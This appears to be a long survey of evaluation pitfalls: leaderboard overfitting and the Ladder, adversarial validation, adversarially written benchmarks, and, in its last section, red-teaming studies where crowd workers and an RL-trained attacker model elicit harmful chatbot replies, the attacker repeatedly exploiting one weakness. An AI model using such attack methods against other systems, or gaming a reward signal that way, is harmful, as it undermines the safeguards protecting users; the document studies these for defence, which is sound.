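With Kaggle's ordinary method, the voting attack produces an error of order $\sqrt{k/n}$. If the number of submissions rises from 500 to 50,000, this error becomes ten times as large, while the Ladder's guaranteed error limit grows by only about 10%. The Ladder's guarantee is still quite loose. For 4,000 rows and 500 submissions, the expression above is already about 0.15 before any constant factor. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can do better than order $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, so a better guarantee than the Ladder's may be possible.

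The Ladder's result is possible because the method guarantees an accurate score only for the best submission so far. Earlier work had shown, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, that no efficient method can accurately score every submission once there are many more than $n^2$ of them and each can depend on earlier scores.

An organiser may not know what margin to choose, so Blum and Hardt give a version of the Ladder that sets its own. It compares the new submission row by row with the best one so far, calculates the standard deviation $s$ of the differences, and requires an improvement of more than $s/\sqrt{n}$. They tested this version with 4,000 public rows against the voting attack, which they strengthened by counting votes only from submissions that had improved the displayed score. The public score under Kaggle's method soon became badly misleading, while the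 Ladder's erred by about as much as one would expect from chance alone.

They then replayed 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams to a contest on predicting the quality of photographs, this time scoring them with the Ladder. Only a few of the top ten places changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. There had been little overfitting in that contest, so the replay doesn't show that the Ladder would have improved it. It does suggest that organisers could use the rule without greatly changing the rankings in an honest contest.

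A contestant with several accounts can get around part of the protection, since each account has its own record of scores. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test rows needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest avoiding the problem by keeping one record for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team.

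### What happened in real contests

Contestants can overfit to a leaderboard by accident, and *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) points out that showing every score does not protect careless contestants from this. A team that tries fifty small changes and keeps whichever ones raise its public score is carrying out a mild version of the voting attack.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions, to see how often contestants overfitted to the public rows. If they had, their public scores would have kept rising while their private scores levelled off.

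In most contests, the public and private scores rose together. Among the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average gap was usually less than two points, and the private score was higher about as often as the public one. Five unusual contests had larger gaps. The organisers of one had not split the test rows into similar public and private parts. Another used data from only seven people, and the other three had a public or private part with between 90 and 209 rows.

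Roelofs and colleagues found more signs of overfitting when they looked only at the top 10% of submissions, but the effect was still typically less than one percentage point. They suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against such overfitting.

Blum and Hardt's work offers a possible explanation. Contestants who use the public score only to check whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best are, in effect, following the Ladder rule. Contestants also had little reason to attack the public leaderboard, because it didn't decide the prizes. The results therefore reflect the behavior of people who were mostly trying to build good models, and are much weaker evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

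*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) studied automatic searches for a model's best settings and looked for cases where the validation score led to worse settings than the search had already found. About 40% of the searches had this problem to some degree. Neural networks were more prone to it than most other models.

Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models that started in 2023, gave developers a reason to chase a high rank and a way to do it. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site calculates each model's score from these votes. It has no fixed test set to memorise, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the organisers had let some developers test many versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested at least 27 versions before it released Llama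 4.

If $N$ versions have measured scores $\hat\beta_1,\ldots,\hat\beta_N$, the developer can publish

$$\hat\beta_{\text{best}}=\max(\hat\beta_1,\ldots,\hat\beta_N)$$

Luck affects every measured score, and it probably raised the highest one. If 27 identical models were each scored with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high.

To see whether this happens on the real site, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were around 20 points, so chance could easily explain the difference, but a developer who published only the higher score would still get a better rank. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

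The site also gave developers data. The team estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the votes and questions, while 83 models with publicly available weights together received about 30%. When the team trained a model on a mixture that was 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks.

The researchers had no access to the scores of Meta's private versions, so they couldn't measure how much Meta gained by choosing among them. Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models in the ranking and had complained to the organisers about how those models were treated. But the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The team recommends that the site publish every score and limit private testing to perhaps three versions at a time. A contest with a private test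 set would instead have dealt with the luck by scoring the chosen version again on that set.

### The train–test classifier

Roelofs and colleagues concluded that differences between the data sets may be a more pressing problem than repeated use of a test set. Contestants already had the train–test classifier to look for such differences. The usual procedure is as follows:

1. Combine the training and test rows in one table. Remove the original labels, which are missing from the test rows anyway, and any column that merely numbers the rows.
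2. Give every row a new label, 0 if it came from the training set and 1 if it came from the test set.
3. Divide the table at random into, say, five parts. Train a classifier on four of them and use it to predict the fifth, then repeat until every part has had its turn. This is cross-validation, and it ensures that the prediction for each row comes from a model that has not memorised that row.
4. Calculate the AUC from these predictions. The closer it is to 0.5, the less difference the classifier found.
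5. If the AUC is high, find out which columns the classifier relied on most, and decide whether those differences matter for the original task.
6. Sort the training rows by their predicted probability of being test rows. Use the highest-ranked ones as the validation set.

Contestants wanted the classifier for the last step. They can't see the test labels, but they have labels for the training rows that look most like test rows. A model that does well on those rows should have a better chance of doing well on the test set.

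Zając tried the method on two contests in 2016. On the Santander data, where the training and test sets were alike, random forests, which combine many decision trees, separated the two sets no better than the simple classifier had. The AUC was 50.05% with 10 trees and 49.95% with 100. According to FastML, a random forest did much better than logistic regression (a simpler model that turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability) in ordinary validation, and the private leaderboard showed the same result.

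The other contest was a tournament run by Numerai on financial data. There the train–test classifier had an AUC of 0.87. FastML's *Adversarial validation, part two*, compares three models on ordinary validation and on the leaderboard:

| Model | Validation AUC | Leaderboard AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 52.67% | 51.71% |
| Logistic regression with rescaled inputs | 53.52% | 52.78% |
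| The same with products of inputs added | 53.62% | 51.78% |

The last model did best in validation but turned out to be almost as weak as the first. Zając then used the 5,000 training rows that looked most like test rows as a new validation set. Only about 50 training rows had a predicted probability of being test rows above one half, so most of the 5,000 still looked more like training rows.

By this time the tournament had changed its measure to log loss, the average of $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gave the correct answer. Lower is better. On the new validation set, plain logistic regression scored 0.6922 and the model with products of inputs scored 0.6958. Their final scores on the private leaderboard were 0.6916 and 0.6954, so the validation scores ranked the two models correctly and were within 0.0006 of the final ones.

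This is weak evidence that the method works. With two models, a coin toss would rank them correctly half the time. The comparison also changed both the measure and the round of the tournament, and it doesn't include a log loss from ordinary validation, which might have produced the same order. By AUC, the new validation set still put the wrong model slightly ahead, at 52.57% against 52.54%. Neither model was much good. Answering 50% every time gives a log loss of 0.6931, better than the second model's score on the private leaderboard.

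### From probabilities to weights

Instead of choosing some training rows for validation, a developer can keep them all and give more weight to those that resemble test rows. The classifier's predictions are enough to calculate the weights. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a row with inputs $x$ is a test row, and let $P_{\text{train}}(x)$ and $P_{\text{test}}(x)$ be how common such inputs are in each distribution. By Bayes's rule, a perfect classifier would give

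$$p(x)=\frac{n_{\text{test}}\,P_{\text{test}}(x)}{n_{\text{test}}\,P_{\text{test}}(x)+n_{\text{train}}\,P_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

where $n_{\text{train}}$ and $n_{\text{test}}$ are the numbers of rows. Dividing $p(x)$ by $1-p(x)$ removes the denominator:

$$\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)}=\frac{n_{\text{test}}\,P_{\text{test}}(x)}{n_{\text{train}}\,P_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

The weight should be the ratio of the two distributions, so

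$$w(x)=\frac{P_{\text{test}}(x)}{P_{\text{train}}(x)}=\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)}\cdot\frac{n_{\text{train}}}{n_{\text{test}}}$$

With 8,000 training rows and 2,000 test rows, the classifier should give every row a probability of 0.2 if the sets are alike, and each weight is then 0.25 × 4 = 1. A training row with $p = 0.5$ has a weight of 1 × 4 = 4. Both sets contain about the same number of rows like it, but the training set is four times as large, so such rows are four times as common in the test distribution as in the training distribution.

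With these weights, the average error on training data equals the average error on test data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

This is true only if inputs relate to labels in the same way in both sets and the training set includes every kind of input found in the test set. When the inputs change but their relation to the labels does not, statisticians call it covariate shift.

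Large weights cause trouble even when these conditions hold. In the same example, a row with $p = 0.99$ has a weight of 396. If 1,000 other rows each have a weight of 1, the usual measure of effective sample size,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

comes to about 12. The developer has 1,001 rows but an estimate about as unsteady as one from a dozen.

The idea predates Kaggle. Pan and colleagues compare the classifier's prediction to the propensity score, which Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin introduced in 1983. The propensity score is the estimated probability that a person received a treatment, and researchers use it to compare treated and untreated people who were otherwise similar. In 2007 Steffen Bickel, Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer applied the same reasoning to machine learning. They showed how to get the weights that correct for covariate shift from a classifier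 that separates training from test data, without estimating the two distributions separately.

Statisticians also have a long-standing interest in whether two samples come from the same distribution. Tests for a single measurement are simple, but they don't extend easily to rows with hundreds of columns. In 2003 the statistician Jerome Friedman proposed training a classifier to separate the samples and then applying an ordinary test to its scores, which reduces the many columns to one number per row. David Lopez-Paz and Maxime Oquab returned to the idea in 2017 and used the classifier's accuracy on held-out rows as the test. If the samples are alike and of equal size, the accuracy on $n$ such rows has a mean of one half and a standard deviation of

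$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}}$$

With 1,000 held-out rows, the standard error of the accuracy is about 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy above 52.6% would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. A developer can use this test to check whether a difference is real, but the AUC is a better guide to its size, since with millions of rows even a trivial difference will be statistically significant.

### Trials at Uber and in credit scoring

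Pan and colleagues tested three uses of the train–test classifier in an Uber system that decides which customers receive promotions. They had four snapshots of customer data from November 2019 to February 2020, each with 309 columns. They trained on the first snapshot and tested on the other three. The classifier could tell the first and second snapshots apart perfectly.

One method chose a validation set that resembled the test data, and another weighted the training rows. The third removed the columns that the train–test classifier relied on most, retrained the classifier, and repeated both steps until its AUC fell below a set limit. The main model was a set of boosted trees, which adds decision trees one at a time until the validation score stops improving, so the choice of validation set can affect the finished model.

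Pan and colleagues also tried the methods on seven public datasets from a contest on data that change over time. On the one with similar training and test sets, the methods made no real difference. The table shows the Uber results, with the test AUC averaged over the three later snapshots, and the number of the other six public datasets on which each method improved results.

| Method | Validation AUC at Uber | Test AUC at Uber | Public datasets improved |
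|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 65.3% | 62.0% | – |
| Test-like validation set | 65.1% | 62.0% | 0 of 6 |
| Weighting | 69.2% | 62.5% | 0 of 6 |
| Dropping columns (boosted trees) | 69.3% | 64.2% | 4 of 6 |
| Dropping columns (single decision tree) | 69.0% | 62.4% | 6 of 6 |
| Dropping columns (random forest) | 69.0% | 62.4% | 6 of 6 |

Dropping columns did best, but the results varied a lot with the version and the dataset. The version that used boosted trees to choose the columns removed 28 at Uber and gave the largest improvement there. On one public dataset, it reduced the test AUC from 64.1% to 52.4%, presumably because it removed columns the model needed. A developer would have had no reliable way to know in advance which version to use.

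It is not very surprising that the other two methods, the ones contestants mostly used, did poorly. Pan and colleagues suspect that noise in the classifier's probabilities caused the poor results. A more basic problem is that if a classifier can separate two sets almost perfectly, hardly any training rows resemble test rows, so there are few to select or give more weight to.

Dropping columns also did not make validation more trustworthy. At Uber, the best method improved the model but widened the gap between validation and test AUC to 5.0 points, from 3.3 without any adjustment. The validation score therefore became a worse guide to later performance.

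*Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* tried similar methods on loans from the American company Lending Club. The training set had 247,276 loans from January 2018 to June 2019, and the test set had 29,409 from the following 15 months. The classifier that separated the two sets had an AUC of 0.968. Some of the difference between the sets may come from how the researchers prepared the data. They kept only loans that borrowers had fully repaid or the lender had written off, so a recent loan was included only if it ended early.

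A model with ordinary cross-validation had a test AUC of 0.7237. Keeping only the 75% of training loans that looked most like test loans raised it to 0.7315. The best result, 0.7327, came from training on all the loans but using only the most test-like 40% for validation. Weighting reduced the AUC to 0.7202, but the researchers used $p$ itself as the weight instead of $p/(1-p)$, so this was not a fair trial of weighting. In the example with 8,000 and 2,000 rows, their method would count a row with $p = 0.5$ 2.5 times as much as a row with $p = 0.2$, instead of four times as much.

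The best improvement was less than one point of AUC, and that figure is probably too high, because for each of the two successful methods the researchers tried 20 cut-offs and reported the one that scored best on the test set. This is a small-scale version of what contestants do when they keep the submission with the best public score, and the researchers had no private set on which to check the result.

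### What the classifier misses

A train–test classifier uses only the inputs, so it can't detect a change in how they relate to the labels. For example, a recession might make borrowers with a certain income and credit history twice as likely to default. If the same kinds of people apply for loans as before, the classifier's AUC will be 0.5, but a model trained on the old loans will be wrong about the new ones. Weighting can't fix this, because every row's weight will be 1.

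Adversarial validation can also give a false alarm. If the training rows are numbered from 1 to 8,000 and the test rows from 8,001 to 10,000, a classifier given those numbers will have a perfect AUC. The same is true of a date column when the test data are newer. Neither result shows whether a model that ignores those columns will do badly. Zając therefore removed the identification column before training his classifier. Deciding whether to remove other columns is harder, as the Uber trials showed, because a column that differs between the training and test data may still be one of the most useful.

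The method also needs the test inputs in advance. Contestants have them from the start, and a company that scores all its customers once a month has them before it makes its predictions. A service that answers each request as it arrives has to collect a batch first, and it will have answered some requests by then.

Even a correct alarm doesn't reveal why the inputs have changed. They might come from new customers, a new camera or somebody attacking the system. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, tried to distinguish attacks from harmless changes. Their test compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones, using the internal features that an image classifier calculates for each image. Like adversarial validation, it checks whether the two samples differ, but it doesn't train a classifier to tell them apart.

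The test combines two measurements. One is the spread of the features, which is roughly

$$V = 1 - \text{average similarity between different images in the batch}$$

and the test uses the squared difference between the $V$ of the incoming batch and that of the reference set. The other measures how each image's features vary when the tester adds random noise to it. Attacked images tend to lie close to the boundary between two classes, so their features should respond differently to noise.

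To decide whether a difference is large enough to matter, the test mixes the two groups of images, divides them at random into groups of the original sizes and measures the difference again. It repeats this many times and flags the batch if the real difference is larger than 95% of the random ones. When the incoming images come from the same distribution as the reference set, this limits false alarms to 5%.

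Harmless change can still cause more false alarms than that. Zhou and colleagues tested a model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, on batches of 50 clean images from CIFAR-10.1, a separate set for the same task. The noise measurement wrongly flagged 7.77% of these batches and the spread measurement 9.75%. Both flagged every batch of attacked images. When the team raised the thresholds until only 1% of the harmless batches were flagged, the noise measurement still flagged 99.57% of the attacked batches and the spread measurement 99.93%.

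These figures come from one collection of images, one kind of attack and one harmless change that the team had available when it set the thresholds. They also describe each measurement alone, not the combined test. A defender can't set a threshold in the same way for a harmless change they haven't seen yet.

Attackers can make detection harder by sending fewer altered images. In another experiment, with a reference set of 100, the combined test caught 65% of batches of 50 when one image in 10 was attacked and 15% when one in 20 was. When one in 50 was attacked, it flagged 5% of batches, no more than its false alarm rate. Larger batches gave only limited help. With one attacked image in 50, the test caught only 11% of batches of 1,000.

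Zhou and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks, which aimed to fool both the classifier and the test. Against one, the spread measurement's detection rate for batches of ten fell from 100% to 18.6%, while the combined test still caught 81.8%. Against another, the combined test caught only 44.8%, even with batches of 50.

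## Test questions written to defeat a model, from 2017

The train–test classifier uses existing test data. Starting in 2017, researchers working on language also asked people to write new test questions that would defeat a particular model.

Researchers began writing questions to defeat models because their usual tests had become too easy. Models took about a year to catch up with people on GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018. Small improvements are also harder to measure near the top of a scale. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) say that a few thousand questions are enough to detect a rise in accuracy from 80% to 81%, but that a rise from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many.

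The usual procedure, adversarial data collection, works like this:

1. A writer composes a question, along with the correct answer, and submits it to the model.
2. The writer sees the model's answer straight away. If it is right, the writer tries again, up to a set limit.
3. If it is wrong, other people check that the question makes sense and that the writer's answer is correct.
4. The questions that pass this check go into the test set. The organisers may also train a stronger model on some of them and start another round.

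The check in step 3 is essential because selecting the questions a model fails also selects questions whose writers made mistakes. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 questions have the wrong answer in the key, and that a model gets 90% of the other 980 right. It gets 98 sound questions wrong and is also marked wrong on all 20 faulty ones. Faulty questions make up 2% of the original set but 17% of the failures.

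### Early contests and machine filters

*Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes Build It Break It, The Language Edition, an early contest in which some teams built language systems and others wrote examples to break them. One task was to judge whether a text expresses a favourable opinion, and another was to answer questions about who did what to whom in a sentence. The organisers wanted to test how the systems handled language unlike their training data.

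A program can also select the wrong answers for a test. *SWAG* (2018) introduced a multiple-choice test of predicting what happens next in a video from written descriptions. A language model wrote the wrong endings. The researchers then trained classifiers to pick the right ending from stylistic features alone, such as its length and most common words, and repeatedly replaced wrong endings that were too easy to spot. The classifiers' accuracy fell from 60% to nearly chance. *HellaSwag* (2019) used stronger models to write and filter the wrong endings, and recommended that benchmarks keep changing as models improve.

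### Adversarial NLI and Dynabench

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used human writers in three rounds. In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a passage and a statement and decides whether the passage implies the statement, contradicts it or does neither. The writers received a passage and one of these three labels, and had to write a statement that fitted the label but the model would get wrong. They had five tries per passage in the first round and ten in the later ones.

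In the first round, the writers tried to defeat BERT, a Google language model from 2018. In the other two, they faced a group of RoBERTa models, a stronger design from Facebook, which the researchers had also trained on examples from the earlier rounds. The rounds produced about 19,000, 47,000 and 103,000 examples. The model had answered many of the training examples correctly, but the three test sets, with 3,200 examples in all, contain only examples that the model got wrong and that other people had confirmed.

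The models became harder to defeat. Confirmed failures made up 18.3% of attempts in the first round and 8.1% in the second. In the third round, when the researchers added news, fiction and other kinds of text, the rate rose slightly to 8.6%, but it fell to 6.9% on Wikipedia passages alone.

Two years later, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, presented a public website where people could write such questions for several tasks:

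| Task | Rounds | Examples | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.2% |
| Questions about a passage | 2 | 36,406 | 33.7% |
| Judging opinions | 3 | 19,975 | 35.0% |
| Detecting hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | 43.9% |

Judging by the totals, nearly all the inference examples came from Adversarial NLI, for which Nie and colleagues had reported an overall failure rate of 9.5%. The 9.5% was therefore probably calculated from all attempts, and the 33.2% from only the examples the researchers kept.

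### How selection changes the ranking

The main objection to these test sets is that they are unfair to the model that helped to make them. Suppose models A and B each answer 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, and the organisers keep only the 200 that A misses. A now scores 0. The score of B depends on how many of the same questions it misses:

$$\text{score of } B = 1-\frac{\text{questions that both miss}}{\text{questions that } A \text{ misses}}$$

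If B's errors are independent of A's, B misses 20% of the 200 questions, or 40, and scores 80%. If B shares half of A's errors, it misses 100 and scores 50%. In both cases B seems far better than A, although they are equally good on the full set. If the organisers had kept the questions B failed instead, A would have seemed better.

A better model can even score lower than a worse one. Suppose model C answers 90% of the 1,000 questions correctly, and all 100 of its errors are among the 200 that A misses. C scores 50% on the selected questions, while B, whose errors are independent of A's, scores 80%. Bowman and Dahl warn that this encourages researchers to build models that are different without being better. For example, a developer could avoid A's training data so that the new model makes different mistakes.

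The table shows Nie and colleagues' results for BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI, an ordinary inference test, and on each round's test set after training on the earlier rounds. In the last two rows, RoBERTa also had some additional training data. Guessing would score about 33%.

| Test set | Written against | BERT | RoBERTa | BERT on SNLI | RoBERTa on SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | BERT | 0.0% | 47.6% | 91.3% | 92.6% |
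| Round 2 | RoBERTa | 32.6% | 19.3% | 91.3% | 92.8% |
| Round 3 | RoBERTa | 33.4% | 20.4% | 90.9% | 92.9% |

RoBERTa scored slightly higher than BERT on SNLI throughout. In the first round it scored much higher than BERT, sharing about half of BERT's errors, but in the other two it scored 13 points lower than BERT, which did no better than guessing. Nie and colleagues interpret the below-chance scores as a sign that the writers had found weaknesses common to a whole class of models. That may be true, but which of the two models scored higher clearly depended on which one the writers faced.

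In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) separated the effect of selecting questions that fooled a model from the effect of asking people to write hard questions. Using the same passages for every group, they randomly assigned writers to fool BERT, fool another model called ELECTRA, or write questions without seeing a model. On the questions that had fooled BERT, BERT answered none exactly and RoBERTa answered 7.3% exactly. On a random sample of the same writers' questions, whether or not they had fooled BERT, BERT scored 29.6% and RoBERTa 28.6%. RoBERTa's lead on the first set therefore came from the selection alone. The lead was small because RoBERTa also missed nearly all the questions that had fooled BERT, so the distortion from selection can be much milder than in Adversarial NLI.

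*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) examined machine filtering with 18 models and four existing tests. The filter trains many weak classifiers on one model's internal description of each question, removes the questions that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats this until few are left to remove. The researchers ran it with each model in turn, then scored all 18 on the remaining questions.

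Stronger filters made the tests harder for nearly every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on one inference test before filtering, but none scored above 45% after the strongest model had filtered it. The ranking changed with the choice of filter, and models built from the same pretrained model as the filter did especially badly. Some of the changes in rank were probably noise, because the scores were so close together, between about 35% and 45%, that a few questions could move a model several places. The filter also kept a disproportionate number of questions whose answers people disagreed about.

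Bowman and Dahl add that filtering narrows what a test covers. For example, if the filtering model handles negation well, filtering removes most questions about negation, and a new model that is bad at negation does not lose points for it.

### Several models, repeated rounds and ordinary questions

Kiela and colleagues accept much of this criticism and suggest three remedies. Organisers can have writers face several models of different designs, so that the questions depend less on the quirks of one. This is fairer to those models, but it can still favour others. If A and B make independent errors and the organisers keep only the 40 questions that both miss, A and B each score 0, while an equally good third model with independent errors still scores 80%. Kiela and colleagues concede that nobody can include models that don't exist yet.

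They also recommend repeating the rounds and scoring each model on all of them. Otherwise, a model could fix its latest weakness and bring back an old one unnoticed. The results in the table above suggest another benefit, since a model with an unfair advantage in one round may be at a disadvantage in the next. But an Adversarial NLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for earlier inference tests.

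The simplest remedy is to report results on ordinary questions too, which would have immediately exposed the reversals in Adversarial NLI. Kaushik and colleagues' results also support mixing ordinary and adversarial questions in training. After training only on questions that had fooled BERT, RoBERTa gave the exact answer to 41.4% of questions on an ordinary test, compared with 51.0% after training on the same number of questions from people who had not seen a model. When the researchers added each set to the original training data, the scores were 72.6% and 73.0%, respectively. Training on adversarial questions alone did raise RoBERTa's score on other adversarial tests by 6 to 9 points.

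Bowman and Dahl prefer to keep ordinary tests for everyday comparisons and hold occasional contests to measure how hard it is to find valid failures in each system. This avoids the selection problem because different writers try to defeat each system, and their failed attempts count in its favour. The failure rates that Nie and colleagues report are close to such a measure, though the writers and passages would have to be comparable for each system.

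### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to expert knowledge. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics, competed for $500,000 in prizes by writing questions with short, definite answers. Each question first went to several leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A question advanced only if every model answered it incorrectly, except that one model could get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that met this standard, and after expert review the organisers published 2,500.

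In the January 2025 paper, o1 had the best score on the full set, 8.0%. Phan and colleagues say the low scores are partly by design. The organisers had used o1 to help select the questions and had thrown out the ones it got right. Its score therefore mostly reflects lucky guesses and answers that vary from one try to the next, not the share of expert questions it could answer.

Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of questions that had defeated the best models of late 2024, though it used tools, which the models in the original paper didn't have. A new model could score higher on such a set just by making different mistakes from the models used to select the questions, but that can't explain most of the rise since the original paper. Grok 2 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which had no part in the selection, scored only 3.0% and 6.6% in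 that paper, so models of that period evidently failed on mostly the same questions. Better knowledge and reasoning are the obvious explanation, along with the tools, though the questions have also been public since 2025.

A perfect score may not be possible, because experts in the organisers' final audit disagreed with the official answer to an estimated 15.4% of the questions. If all those answers were wrong, a model that was always right would score about 85%, and a score of 74.2% would be closer to the maximum than it appears. But some of the disputed answers are probably correct, because checking them can require an obscure paper or experience of particular experiments.

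### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) looked for failures on easy questions, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam. It kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This is a much weaker filter than the one for Humanity's Last Exam. If each model had an independent 95% chance of being right on each try, a question would still have a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong answer in the 20 tries. The filter therefore tends to find questions that models usually get right but sometimes miss.

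The researchers then wrote variants of each question, changing names or the layout of a picture but not the kind of reasoning required. They kept only variants that a model had also got wrong at least once. Four people tried each original question, and at least three had to answer it correctly. After further checks, the benchmark had 544 questions in 136 families of four.

Each of 18 models answered every question six times. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. This is ordinary accuracy, averaged over all the questions and tries. For consistency, Kelly and colleagues estimated the chance that four answers to the same question would all be right. If $c$ of the six answers were right, that chance is

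$$\mathrm{pass}^4=\binom{c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

A model that gets a question right five times out of six has a single-try accuracy of 83%, but its chance of four right answers in a row is 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are right. The five best models averaged 85.8% on this measure, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Its single-try accuracy was 97.8%, so it would have scored about 70% if its errors had been independent. It scored higher because its errors were concentrated in a few questions.

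These figures are a poor measure of how often models fail on everyday questions, because the researchers chose questions that models had failed. When they cut each family to four questions, they also usually dropped the easiest variant for models. But 16 of the 18 models came out after the questions were complete, so no writer had seen their answers. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which suggests that at least some weaknesses persist in later models.

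The ranking needs more caution. Of the seven models that helped to select the questions or variants, three came from Google, three from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI. OpenAI's newer models took first, second and fourth place. If newer models share errors with older ones from the same developer, as Phang and colleagues' results suggest they might, the selection could have helped OpenAI because it used fewer of OpenAI's models. Kelly and colleagues didn't test this.

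The results also don't prove that people are more reliable than the best models. Working without calculators or other aids, individual people correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions that remained in the benchmark, which is below the single-try scores of the five best models. Nobody asked the people to answer all four questions in a family four times. People were most accurate on questions about pictures, while errors in visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. Longer reasoning helped the models much less with pictures than with arithmetic and text.

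## Red teaming of language models, from crowd workers to paid contests, 2022 to 2026

Red teamers look for replies that a language model shouldn't give at all, such as insults, private data or help with a crime. These failures are usually harder to judge than wrong answers to a test question, because people often disagree about which replies are unacceptable. Two studies from 2022 set the pattern for much of the later work, one using paid people as attackers and the other using a second language model.

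### Crowd workers as attackers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at the AI developer Anthropic with 324 American crowd workers. Each worker chatted with an AI assistant and tried to get it to say harmful things. The assistant gave two replies to each message, and the worker picked the more harmful one. After about four messages, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful) and started a new topic. The workers made 38,961 attacks.

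The researchers assigned models at random, and the workers didn't know which one they were talking to. The models came in three sizes and four kinds. The simplest was a plain language model given one example conversation to make it chat. The second was given 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless replies. The third generated 16 replies to each message, and workers saw the two that a separate "preference model" scored as least harmful. The researchers trained the fourth to write replies that the preference model scored highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

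The preference model had learned from the workers' choices between pairs of replies, so attacks on one model helped build the defences of others.

Workers considered about 35% of their attacks successful. The models that chose among 16 replies were the hardest to attack, though often because they gave evasive answers. The 14 examples did not clearly make models harder to attack, even though they had reduced harmful replies in the team's earlier tests with fixed prompts.

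The study is best known for finding that RLHF models become harder to attack as they get larger, but this trend appeared only in the preference model's scores. The workers' own ratings showed no clear pattern with size. The researchers had trained the RLHF models to get high scores from the preference model, so those scores are weaker evidence than an independent measure would be.

People were not very consistent judges either. Three reviewers reread each of 1,000 conversations and rated them on the same scale. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa:

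$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is how often two raters agree and $P_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. If chance agreement were 50%, a kappa of 0.49 would mean two raters agreed about 75% of the time.

About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attacks. Anthropic paid most of them per set of five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some reused one sentence template with different words. Nobody tried to get the models to write harmful computer code, although their training data included some code. Anthropic's own staff found a kind of attack the workers had missed. A large number of attacks can therefore cover a fairly small part of what might go wrong.

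### One model tests another

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at the AI company DeepMind replaced crowd workers with a program. One language model wrote questions, the chatbot under test answered them, and a classifier picked out the offensive answers. The prompt for the first model was little more than a request for a list of questions to ask someone. The model wrote 500,000 questions, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew offensive replies.

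At such low rates, the classifier's mistakes matter a lot. If it wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless replies, nearly 5,000 of the 18,444 would be false alarms. Perez and colleagues suggest using a poor classifier only to find candidates, which people or other classifiers can check.

They also trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. Training roughly maximised

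$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_r\,\|\,p_0\big)$$

The reward $R$ is high when the classifier rates the reply $y$ to question $x$ as offensive. The second term measures how far the distribution of the attacker's questions, $p_r$, has moved from that of the original model, $p_0$. Without this term, an attacker trained to maximize reward soon generates the same question every time.

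With $\alpha$ at 0.4, the questions were about as difficult and varied as those paid workers had written for an earlier study. With $\alpha$ at 0.3, more than 40% of questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible" because the attacker kept exploiting the same weakness. Although the rate of offensive replies was about eleven times the original 3.7%, the attacker may well have found fewer distinct faults.

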